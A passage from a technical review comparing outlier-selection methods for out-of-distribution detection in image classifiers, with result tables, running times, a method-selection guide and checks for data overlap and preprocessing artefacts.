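Random sampling takes the least computation, so a more elaborate rule for choosing outliers is only worth using if it lowers errors enough to justify the extra training time. In the fullest side-by-side test, from the DOS paper, Jiang and colleagues trained models using random, greedy, posterior and clustered selection on the same known data with two different outlier pools.

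### Six methods on two pools

Every method trained a DenseNet-101 for 100 epochs, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. The table gives average FPR95 over the six usual test sets and accuracy on the known classes. Training without outliers gave an accuracy of 75.6%.

| Method | Selection | FPR95, TI-300K (%) | FPR95, ImageNet-RC (%) | Accuracy, TI-300K (%) | Accuracy, ImageNet-RC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
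| OE | Random | 47.1 | 10.0 | 74.4 | 73.7 |
| Energy margin | Random | 37.7 | 9.4 | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| Outlier class | Random | 39.9 | 7.6 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| NTOM | Greedy | 50.2 | 8.0 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| POEM | Posterior | 55.7 | 6.9 | 63.4 | 72.4 |
| DOS | Clustered | 24.4 | 3.2 | 75.5 | 74.1 |

DOS was best with both pools, but the order of the other methods changed a lot. POEM went from last place with TI-300K to second with ImageNet-RC, and the energy margin went from second to fifth. The DOS team ran these comparisons itself and used default settings for the competing methods. At least one default can't have suited TI-300K, because POEM normally draws 400,000 candidates and the pool has only 300,000 images.

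As in the tests by Chen and colleagues, the pool mattered more than the method. Switching plain OE from TI-300K to ImageNet-RC lowered FPR95 by 37 points, while switching from OE to DOS on TI-300K lowered it by 23. Even the worst method with ImageNet-RC made less than half as many errors as the best method with TI-300K. Part of this gap comes from two test sets of shrunken images that every method nearly solved with ImageNet-RC.

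Jiang's team attributes the poor results with TI-300K to its small size, but another of the team's experiments makes this doubtful. The team used ten ImageNet classes as the known data and trained on random fractions of the 990-class outlier pool. A quarter of that pool is about 320,000 images, slightly more than TI-300K.

| Method | FPR95 with a quarter of the pool (%) | FPR95 with the full pool (%) |
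|---|---|---|
| OE | 26.12 | 23.78 |
| Energy margin | 32.45 | 36.52 |
| NTOM | 66.21 | 52.55 |
| DOS | 21.97 | 20.71 |

OE and DOS performed almost as well with a quarter of the pool as with all of it, and the energy margin performed better with the quarter. Only greedy selection improved substantially with the larger pool. The problem with TI-300K is therefore more likely to be its content than its size, although the two experiments used different known classes and networks.

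The main table also compares methods that differ in both selection rule and loss. To separate the two effects, Jiang and colleagues combined the energy margin loss with each selection rule on TI-300K. Clustering lowered FPR95, but greedy selection raised it to 84.68%, with an AUROC of 52.44%, barely better than guessing. Greedy selection did much better with an outlier class, so a team that changes its loss should test its selection rule again.

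### Differences between test sets

An average over six test sets can hide a method's worst results, so the next table shows FPR95 on house numbers (SVHN) and scenes (Places365) from the same CIFAR-100 runs.

| Method | House numbers, TI-300K (%) | House numbers, ImageNet-RC (%) | Scenes, TI-300K (%) | Scenes, ImageNet-RC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 42.6 | 19.7 | 54.7 | 30.9 |
| Energy margin | 20.6 | 34.0 | 53.2 | 18.6 |
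| NTOM | 28.4 | 12.8 | 60.9 | 29.1 |
| POEM | 63.4 | 18.6 | 59.5 | 19.5 |
| DOS | 13.1 | 4.0 | 59.6 | 12.7 |

With TI-300K, DOS had half the average errors of OE but wrongly accepted more scene images, 59.6% compared with 54.7%. A team that expected mostly scenes and had only this pool would have done better with random outliers and the energy margin. Switching to ImageNet-RC lowered the energy margin's average error rate by 28 points but raised its errors on house numbers from 20.6% to 34.0%.

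Detection scores also don't measure accuracy on the known classes. With TI-300K, POEM's accuracy fell to 63.4%, 12 points below the network trained without outliers. POEM's FPR95 on house numbers is also 63.4%, so the accuracy figure could be a copying error. But Hofmann and colleagues also found a large drop in accuracy when they reran POEM on CIFAR-10. Training with the energy margin loss and random outliers reduced accuracy in both studies, so the loss function probably causes at least part of POEM's drop.

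Losing a few points of accuracy can outweigh a larger gain in detection. If 50 of every 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, switching from OE to the energy margin on TI-300K would make the detector accept about 5 fewer of them. The classifier would also misclassify about 54 more of the 950 known images, though the detector might reject some of those.

### Reruns by other teams

Ming and colleagues had already tested four of these methods on CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC. They also trained a DenseNet-101 for 100 epochs and used the same six sources of test images, but their error rates were about twice as high. NTOM's FPR95, for example, was 19.96% in their runs and 8.0% in those by Jiang's team. Jiang's team cropped the black borders from one set of test images, but this probably didn't lower the error rates, because borders should make images easier to reject.

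Comparing methods using results from different papers can be very misleading. POEM's FPR95 in its own paper is 12 points higher than DOS's in the later DOS paper, but the gap was less than 4 points when one team ran both methods.

POEM appears in enough comparisons to check whether its advantage is consistent. The table gives FPR95 for POEM and two methods that use random outliers. The energy margin is the better baseline for judging POEM's selection because POEM uses the same kind of loss.

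| Source | Known data | Pool | OE (%) | Energy margin (%) | POEM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 19.54 | 19.25 | 15.14 |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | TI-300K | 47.1 | 37.7 | 55.7 |
| Hofmann and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 5.84 | 3.73 | 2.28 |
| Hofmann and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | 60.17 | 51.60 | 50.74 |
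| *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.76 | 18.15 | 17.81 |
| *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K-P | 61.94 | 66.94 | 67.81 |

Three teams found that POEM's selection lowered FPR95 by 1.5 to 4 points with ImageNet-RC. It raised FPR95 by 18 points with TI-300K and changed it by less than a point in the other three rows.

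POEM beats OE by 9 points in the first ImageNet-1K row but loses by 6 in the second, although both studies fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for four passes and used the same four sources of test images. This difference comes from the loss rather than the selection, because POEM stays within a point of the energy margin in both rows. The swapped energy margins printed in the POEM paper may have contributed, though neither study examines this.

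The 2026 subspace paper took the OE, energy-margin and POEM results in its CIFAR-10 row from the 2023 DivOE paper by Zhu and colleagues, so they aren't a new test. The subspace paper's newer baselines mostly change how training arranges the features rather than which outliers the network sees. The best of them on ImageNet-1K, a 2026 method, VPC, had an FPR95 of 56.50%. RecOE reached 36.32%, close to the 36.60% Hofmann and colleagues report for Hopfield Boosting.

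DOS did less well in Hofmann's independent comparison, where its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 3.38%, about a point higher than POEM's. However, DOS classified 94.74% of known images correctly and POEM 89.20%, so many teams would still prefer DOS. On ImageNet-1K, DOS had an FPR95 of 54.71%, three points worse than random outliers with the energy margin, so its lead with ten ImageNet classes may not extend to a thousand.

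Hofmann's team also reran four methods that alter or mix outliers:

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | FPR95, ImageNet-1K (%) | Accuracy, ImageNet-1K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAL | 3.43 | 95.11 | 58.90 | 75.46 |
| DivOE | 3.83 | 94.72 | 51.35 | 74.86 |
| DOE | 4.61 | 94.93 | 81.17 | 64.36 |
| MixOE | 8.17 | 96.60 | 56.20 | 75.47 |

None of the four clearly beat the energy margin with unaltered random outliers, which scored 3.73% and 51.60%. But on CIFAR-10 their accuracy stayed at 94.7% or higher, while the energy margin's fell to 91.32%. DOE failed badly on ImageNet-1K, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 7 points across runs.

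### Near-OOD and far-OOD results in OpenOOD

A shared benchmark could settle some of these disagreements. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 40 methods under one protocol, with three training runs per method on the smaller datasets. Four train on outliers, but NTOM, POEM and DOS are not among them. The published results therefore show how well outlier training works, but not which selection rule is best.

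As in Wan and colleagues' tests, the outliers came from TIN-597 for the CIFAR classifiers and from the other 800 classes for a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes. Each row of the table compares OE with the softmax score and with a strong method, chosen for that row, that needs no outlier collection.

| Known data | Test inputs | AUROC, softmax score (%) | AUROC, OE (%) | AUROC, strong method without outliers (%) |
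|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.03 | 94.82 | 92.68 (RotPred) |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.73 | 96.00 | 96.74 (LogitNorm) |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.27 | 88.30 | 81.05 (largest logit) |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.76 | 81.41 | 85.67 (G-ODIN) |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Near-OOD | 83.34 | 84.84 | 84.13 (RegMixup) |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Far-OOD | 90.13 | 89.02 | 94.49 (NPOS) |

OE did better on near-OOD inputs in every case, by 7 points on CIFAR-100 but less than a point on ImageNet. On far-OOD inputs, it did worse in every case. The comparison favours the methods without outliers because it uses a different competitor for each row, and a team can't know in advance which one will do best on its data. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best on every dataset. Still, a team that expects mostly far-OOD inputs should test a detector without outliers before it builds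 an outlier pool.

MixOE gained little in this benchmark. Its near-OOD AUROC was 88.73% on CIFAR-10 and 80.95% on CIFAR-100, both within a point of the softmax score's AUROC. Jingyang Zhang, the benchmark's first author, also led the work on MixOE, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the small gain. MixOE was designed for fine-grained classes, which this benchmark lacks.

The other two outlier-trained methods, MCD and UDG, also fell short of OE. On CIFAR-100, their near-OOD AUROCs were 77.07% and 78.02%, both below the softmax score's. UDG, which tries to find known-class images in the pool, lowered accuracy on the 200 ImageNet classes from 86.37% to 68.11%. The known classes had already been removed from these pools, so searching for them could not help.

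Wan and colleagues' 2026 comparison gives the same CIFAR results for outlier exposure to a tenth of a point, so it probably isn't an independent confirmation. The benchmark leaves out outlier training on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, partly because outliers that don't overlap with the test data are hard to find.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* does test that setting, with similar results. On near-OOD inputs, RecOE had an FPR95 of 41.18%, compared with 71.16% for Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers. On far-OOD inputs, Mahalanobis++ was slightly better, at 27.93% compared with 31.46%. The near-OOD gain calls for some caution because SSB-hard, a common near-OOD test set, takes its categories from ImageNet-21K, the source of RecOE's outlier pool.

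### Running times

Ming and colleagues timed several methods on RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, using the same DenseNet and ImageNet-RC for each. The FPR95 values are their own results for CIFAR-100.

| Method | Selection | Training time (hours) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy margin | Random | 5.0 | 19.25 |
| NTOM | Greedy | 7.4 | 19.96 |
| POEM | Posterior | 10.3 | 15.14 |

POEM took about twice as long as the energy margin, but its FPR95 was 4 points lower. Stopping the selection partway through training cut POEM's time to 7.9 hours and lowered its AUROC only from 97.79% to 97.33%, still above the energy margin's 96.68%. Elaborate losses can take even more time than selection. SOFL, an older method that uses random outliers, took 14 hours and had an FPR95 of 19.32%.

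Most of POEM's extra time probably goes into scoring candidates. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it. In each pass, POEM trains on 100,000 images, which takes about as much computation as scoring 300,000, and it also scores 400,000 candidates. By this estimate, POEM should need about 2.3 times as much computation as training alone, close to the measured ratio of 2.1.

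For DOS on CIFAR-100 with TI-300K, a training step took 0.384 seconds on a V100 card, including 0.046 seconds for clustering. With 782 steps per pass, 100 passes take about 8.3 hours, including one hour of clustering. Selection takes longer than clustering alone because the network also has to process the candidates. On the ten-class ImageNet task, the 4.5 seconds of clustering per step mentioned earlier add up to about 25 hours over the full training run.

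DOS may need fewer passes, which would offset some of this extra time. Jiang and colleagues found that DOS reached good detection early in training, while random sampling and NTOM were still improving at the hundredth pass. A fair test would give each method the same training time instead of a fixed number of passes.

By the same kind of estimate, Hopfield Boosting would roughly triple the work of training on CIFAR, because it processes 600,000 images after each pass. On ImageNet-1K, where each pass already trains on about 2.6 million images, it would add only about 8%. At test time, it adds the 7.5% overhead mentioned earlier to every input.

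Freezing the network can save far more time than using a faster selection rule. In the 2026 subspace paper, ten passes of OE on CIFAR-10 took about 2.4 minutes on an RTX 4090, and RecOE took 2.8. Four passes of RecOE on ImageNet-1K took about 4.8 hours on two of those cards, while freezing the network and training only the two subspaces took about 30 minutes. FPR95 rose to 46.78%, which is still lower than plain OE's, but accuracy stayed at the original network's 68.72% instead of rising to 75.69%.

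### Choosing a method

A stronger network can also make selection less important. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the ten-class ImageNet task and got an FPR95 of 4.13% with plain OE and 3.41% with DOS. Switching from a DenseNet to CLIP lowered FPR95 by about 20 points with plain OE, while switching from OE to DOS lowered it by at most 3.

The table below suggests where to start. These suggestions are partly judgement, because no study varies pool quality, compute and test inputs together. In every case, the team should also train with random outliers and the same loss, then compare detection and accuracy.

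| Pool | Compute | Expected unfamiliar inputs | Start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the kinds of input the team expects | Any | Any | A second source, then an outlier class with random outliers | Better selection can't add missing content |
| Contains many known-class images | Any | Any | Cleaning, then random outliers | Greedy selection favours the known-class images that remain |
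| Broad and clean | Under an hour | Mostly far-OOD | A detector without outliers, compared with a fine-tuned outlier class | The outliers may add nothing |
| Broad and clean | Under an hour | Mostly near-OOD | Fine-tuning with OE or an outlier class, including related held-out categories | Far-OOD detection may barely improve |
| Broad and clean, small images | Several hours | Near-OOD and far-OOD | DOS, with POEM as an alternative | POEM may lower accuracy on known classes |
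| Broad and clean, full-size photographs, hundreds of known classes | Under an hour | Near-OOD and far-OOD | RecOE with a frozen network | Accuracy depends entirely on the original network |
| Broad and clean, full-size photographs, hundreds of known classes | Several hours | Mostly objects, plants and animals | RecOE or Hopfield Boosting | Both accept many textures |
| Broad and clean, full-size photographs, hundreds of known classes | Several hours | Mostly textures and close-ups | Mahalanobis++, compared with the energy margin and random outliers | Both accept most scenes |

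## Checking that the measured gain is not an artefact of the data

A difference in FPR95 between two outlier pools or selection rules may reflect better recognition of unfamiliar content. It can also come from overlap between the outliers and the test images, from file preparation, or from settings that happen to suit the test set. Four checks catch these errors, as well as the harm that outliers can do to the known classes. The checks for overlap and processing should come first because most of them need no new training runs.

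### Overlap between the pool and the test set

The pool and the test set can share images, classes or a source, and any of these can inflate the results.

Images shared between the pool and the test set include shifted and recoloured copies. The nearest-neighbour search that finds known-class images in the pool will also find these if the team runs it against the test set. The team should remove any matches from the pool rather than the test set, so that the results stay comparable with earlier ones.

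Comparing category names catches classes shared by the outlier and test sets, but it misses similar classes with different names, which can also inflate the measured gain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its outlier class. The model detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. A test set of bottles and cans would have made this detector look excellent, even though it shares no labels with the outliers.

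Two outlier classes is an extreme case, and the effect should be smaller with a broad pool. The study measured resemblance by using BERT, a language model, to compare class names. A team can do the same for its own test classes and plot each class's AUROC against its similarity to the nearest outlier class. If the gain disappears for the least similar classes, the average gain mostly reflects which classes are in the test set.

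A shared source is easier to miss, and it can enter through a pretrained network. The same study compared 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD, a test set of ImageNet-21K pictures from outside the 1,000 known classes. AUROC jumped for the top networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on the known classes hardly differed from that of the networks closest to them. A team should therefore check what its network was pretrained on as well as what is in its pool.

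The time-series benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (May 2026) prevents training outliers and test outliers from sharing a source. Each of its 158 datasets takes a turn as the known data. Other datasets with the same kind of signal count as near-OOD, and the rest count as far-OOD. If the test inputs are near-OOD, all the training outliers must be far-OOD, and vice versa. For example, a classifier of heartbeat recordings that will be tested on other heartbeat recordings trains on outliers such as motion and audio signals.

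Outliers helped little under this rule. On near-OOD inputs, plain OE had an FPR95 of 72.59% on the single-channel datasets and 76.06% on the multichannel ones. An ordinary network with the softmax score and no outliers did better, at 66.99% and 62.54%. The paper's own method, HyperTF, uses outliers in a different loss. Outliers lowered its FPR95 by about one percentage point or less in three of four comparisons and raised it from 3.30% to 4.21% in the fourth. The benchmark has no runs with overlapping sources, so it can't show how much overlap would have improved these methods' measured results.

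The rule is too strict for a team that expects near-OOD inputs and has collected related categories to train on. Such a team can instead use different categories for training, validation and testing, as Roy and colleagues did with skin conditions.

The rule also doesn't address overlap between the known data and the test data. Two datasets in the benchmark, FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, seem to be the same task with different amounts of training data, since both have 2,850 test series of 301 points in two classes. When one is the known data, the other counts as near-OOD, so a detector that correctly accepts series from the other dataset gets a worse score.

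### Traces of resizing

Shrinking a 256×256 photograph to fit a 32×32 input turns each 8×8 block into one pixel. A program can keep one of the block's 64 pixels or average them all. Suppose the camera adds independent random noise to each pixel, with a standard deviation of 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Keeping one pixel leaves the standard deviation at 8, but averaging all 64 reduces it to 1. The noise in the difference between two neighbouring pixels then has a standard deviation of about 11 in the first version and 1.4 in the second. Both versions show the same scene, but a network could tell them apart from a small patch.

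As with blur, OE can train a network to use this difference. The network will then also reject test images that went through the same program as the outliers, whatever those test images show.

In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) developed a detector that learns by comparing each image with altered versions of itself. They found that the usual OOD test sets looked very different from known datasets such as CIFAR, and released replacements, LSUN_fix and ImageNet_fix, with new preprocessing scripts to generate them. The new preprocessing suggests that the old preprocessing was at least part of the problem.

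Another hint comes from Jiang and colleagues, who applied two scores to a network trained on CIFAR-100 without outliers. The softmax score accepted similar shares of three sets of scenes (83.0% of Places365, 82.3% of LSUN-resize and 84.2% of iSUN). The Mahalanobis distance, which compares features, accepted 94.2% of Places365 but only 23.7% of LSUN-resize and 23.3% of iSUN. Differences between the scenes could explain part of this gap, but the network's features probably also reflect how the images were shrunk.

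### Results without the resized test sets

A team can estimate how much these two sets affect a published comparison by leaving them out of the average. The table does this for three of the methods that Jiang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100. The last column is calculated from their results for each test set, and they do not report it themselves.

| Pool | Method | FPR95, all six sets (%) | FPR95 without LSUN-resize and iSUN (%) |
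|---|---|---|---|
| TI-300K | OE | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| TI-300K | NTOM | 50.2 | 44.6 |
| TI-300K | DOS | 24.4 | 31.9 |
| ImageNet-RC | OE | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| ImageNet-RC | NTOM | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet-RC | DOS | 3.2 | 4.8 |

By this calculation, the gap between the two pools for OE narrows from 37.1 points to 32.1, so most of the advantage of ImageNet-RC remains. Leaving out LSUN-crop as well narrows the gap only slightly more, to 31.6 points. This check matters because LSUN-crop's images are crops, like those in ImageNet-RC.

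The comparison between methods changes more when the two resized sets are excluded. With TI-300K, the lead of DOS over OE shrinks from 22.7 points to 15.2, so the resized sets accounted for over half of the total difference across the six sets. NTOM goes from 3 points worse than OE to 2.5 points better. With ImageNet-RC, the lead of DOS over OE grows from about 7 points to about 10, because neither method accepted any of the resized images, and including those sets had narrowed the gap between their averages.

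These averages can't rule out traces in the remaining sets, since their images also had to fit a 32×32 input. Three direct tests are more informative:

1. Calculate the average difference between neighbouring pixels in each image, and use this one number as an OOD score. If its AUROC is close to the detector's, the test set says little about whether the detector recognises content.
2. Go back to the full-size test images and shrink them with the program that produced the known images. A large rise in FPR95 suggests that the detector relied on the old processing.
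3. Put new pictures of the known classes through the test set's original processing. If the detector rejects far more than 5% of them, it may be reacting to the processing, although the new pictures could also differ in other ways.

Keeping the sources separate doesn't solve this problem. The time-series benchmark uses linear interpolation to stretch or shorten every OOD series to the length of the known series. The single-channel datasets have between 15 and 2,844 points per series. A series of 24 electricity readings stretched to 2,844 points would have more than 120 points on each straight line between readings. If a series has too few channels, the benchmark repeats the existing ones.

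Near-OOD and far-OOD series both go through this procedure. A network trained on one group could therefore learn to reject straight lines and identical channels, and do well on the other group for that reason. The training recipe reduces this risk somewhat because it crops known series to between 75% and 99% of their length and stretches them back, which could hide mild stretching but not repeated channels. The paper doesn't measure the effect, so this is only a possible weakness.

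### Settings chosen on the test data

If a team tries many settings and reports the one with the best test result, part of the gain is luck. Suppose a team runs twenty equally good settings once each, and FPR95 follows a normal distribution with the standard deviation found between runs of DOS, 1.36 points. The best setting will look about 2.5 points better than average, which is as large as many of the published gains from better selection.

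Settings can also suit one kind of OOD input at the expense of others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* measured the benefit of choosing features using the test data on ImageNet. For each of four networks, it used features of both known and test OOD images to find the main directions in which they varied. It then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance.

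AUROC rose by over 10 points on average, but the benefit didn't transfer. For one of the networks, a vision transformer, directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on textures and on iNaturalist's photographs of species. Because the procedure uses the test inputs, the study presents it as an ideal that no real detector can reach. The study didn't train on outliers, so it is only indirect evidence about tuning λ or a mining threshold, but gains from tuning either could also fail to transfer.

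The remedy is to choose settings on a third set of outliers that shares no images, classes or source with the pool or the test set. Outliers held out from the pool are easier to get, but they were processed the same way as the training outliers and have the same gaps in coverage. Chen and colleagues missed the best q for CIFAR-100 because they chose it on outliers held out from the pool.

A team should use the third set for every choice that could affect the result, including when to stop training and which pool to use, because comparing five pools on the test set and keeping the best is also tuning. It should then run the test once and repeat the training with several random seeds. If the team changes something after a disappointing result, it needs a new test set for the next figure.

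### Accuracy on ordinary and altered known images

FPR95 can improve while the classifier gets worse, so every comparison should include accuracy on the known classes. When HyperTF trained with outliers, its classification F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.53% to 79.14% on the single-channel time series and from 81.74% to 80.73% on the multichannel ones. The outliers lowered FPR95 by only 0.35 points on the single-channel near-OOD test, so many teams would prefer the version without them.

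Batch normalisation, which rescales features using their average and spread, can cause some of this kind of damage. During training, its layers keep running estimates of both values for use at test time. If outliers contribute to these estimates, the network later rescales known images with values that don't quite fit them. HyperTF updates the estimates with known data only, so something else must have lowered its scores. A team whose training code includes outliers in the estimates can recompute them from known images alone and measure accuracy again, which takes minutes.

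The team should also test known-class images that look different from the training data, such as blurred photographs or pictures from another camera. The July 2025 study *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* did this for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with TIN-597 as the outlier pool. It used the standard OE loss with λ = 0.5, trained for 100 passes and averaged over three runs. The altered images came from three places:

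- STL-10, a separate dataset with nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes
- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds shrunken ImageNet pictures
- CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, fog and heavy compression, to CIFAR-10 images.

The accuracy loss of over 10% mentioned earlier was on these images. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images also fell. Detection improved on most test sets, but not on MNIST.

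The pool's source may explain part of the loss. TIN-597 consists of ImageNet pictures, as do STL-10 and part of CINIC-10. Training the network to be unconfident on ImageNet pictures of other things could make it worse at recognising an ImageNet picture of a cat. This can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10-C contains no ImageNet pictures. Repeating the test with TI-300K as the pool would help separate the effect of the source from that of OE itself.

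Whether the loss matters depends on the system. A hospital that buys a new scanner probably wants its classifier to keep working on the new images rather than reject them all as unfamiliar. A team with that need should measure both accuracy and the rejection rate on altered images.

Images from known classes that show several objects need a similar check. A picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may get low confidence because both labels are right. The same study found that, in networks trained without OE, scores based on logits separated such ImageNet pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Since OE also uses low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar, a team should check that it doesn't cause more of these pictures to be rejected.

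### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 is near zero on some test sets but high on others with similar content | Traces of resizing or cropping | Prepare the test images again with the known data's program |
| A simple measure of pixel roughness detects the test set almost as well as the network does | The test set differs in processing as well as content | Replace the set, or report the average without it |
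| The gain is large only on a test set from the same parent collection as the pool | Shared source | Remove that source from the pool and retrain with the same number of outliers |
| The gain disappears for test classes that don't resemble any outlier | The test classes are close relatives of the outlier classes | Plot AUROC against similarity to the nearest outlier class |
| Detection is unusually good before any training on outliers | The pretraining data included the test source | Compare with a network pretrained on other data |
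| Results are much better in validation than on the test set | The validation outliers come from the pool | Choose the settings again on a separate source |
| A gain disappears on a new test set | Someone chose the settings on the old one | Fix the settings, then compare both methods on several new sets |
| Accuracy falls on ordinary known images | Known-class images in the pool, too much weight on the outlier loss, or mixed normalisation values | Inspect the outliers with the most confident predictions, lower λ, and recompute the normalisation values |
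| Accuracy falls mainly on altered known images | The network treats an unfamiliar appearance as unfamiliar content | Retrain with a pool from another source, and test on corrupted known images |
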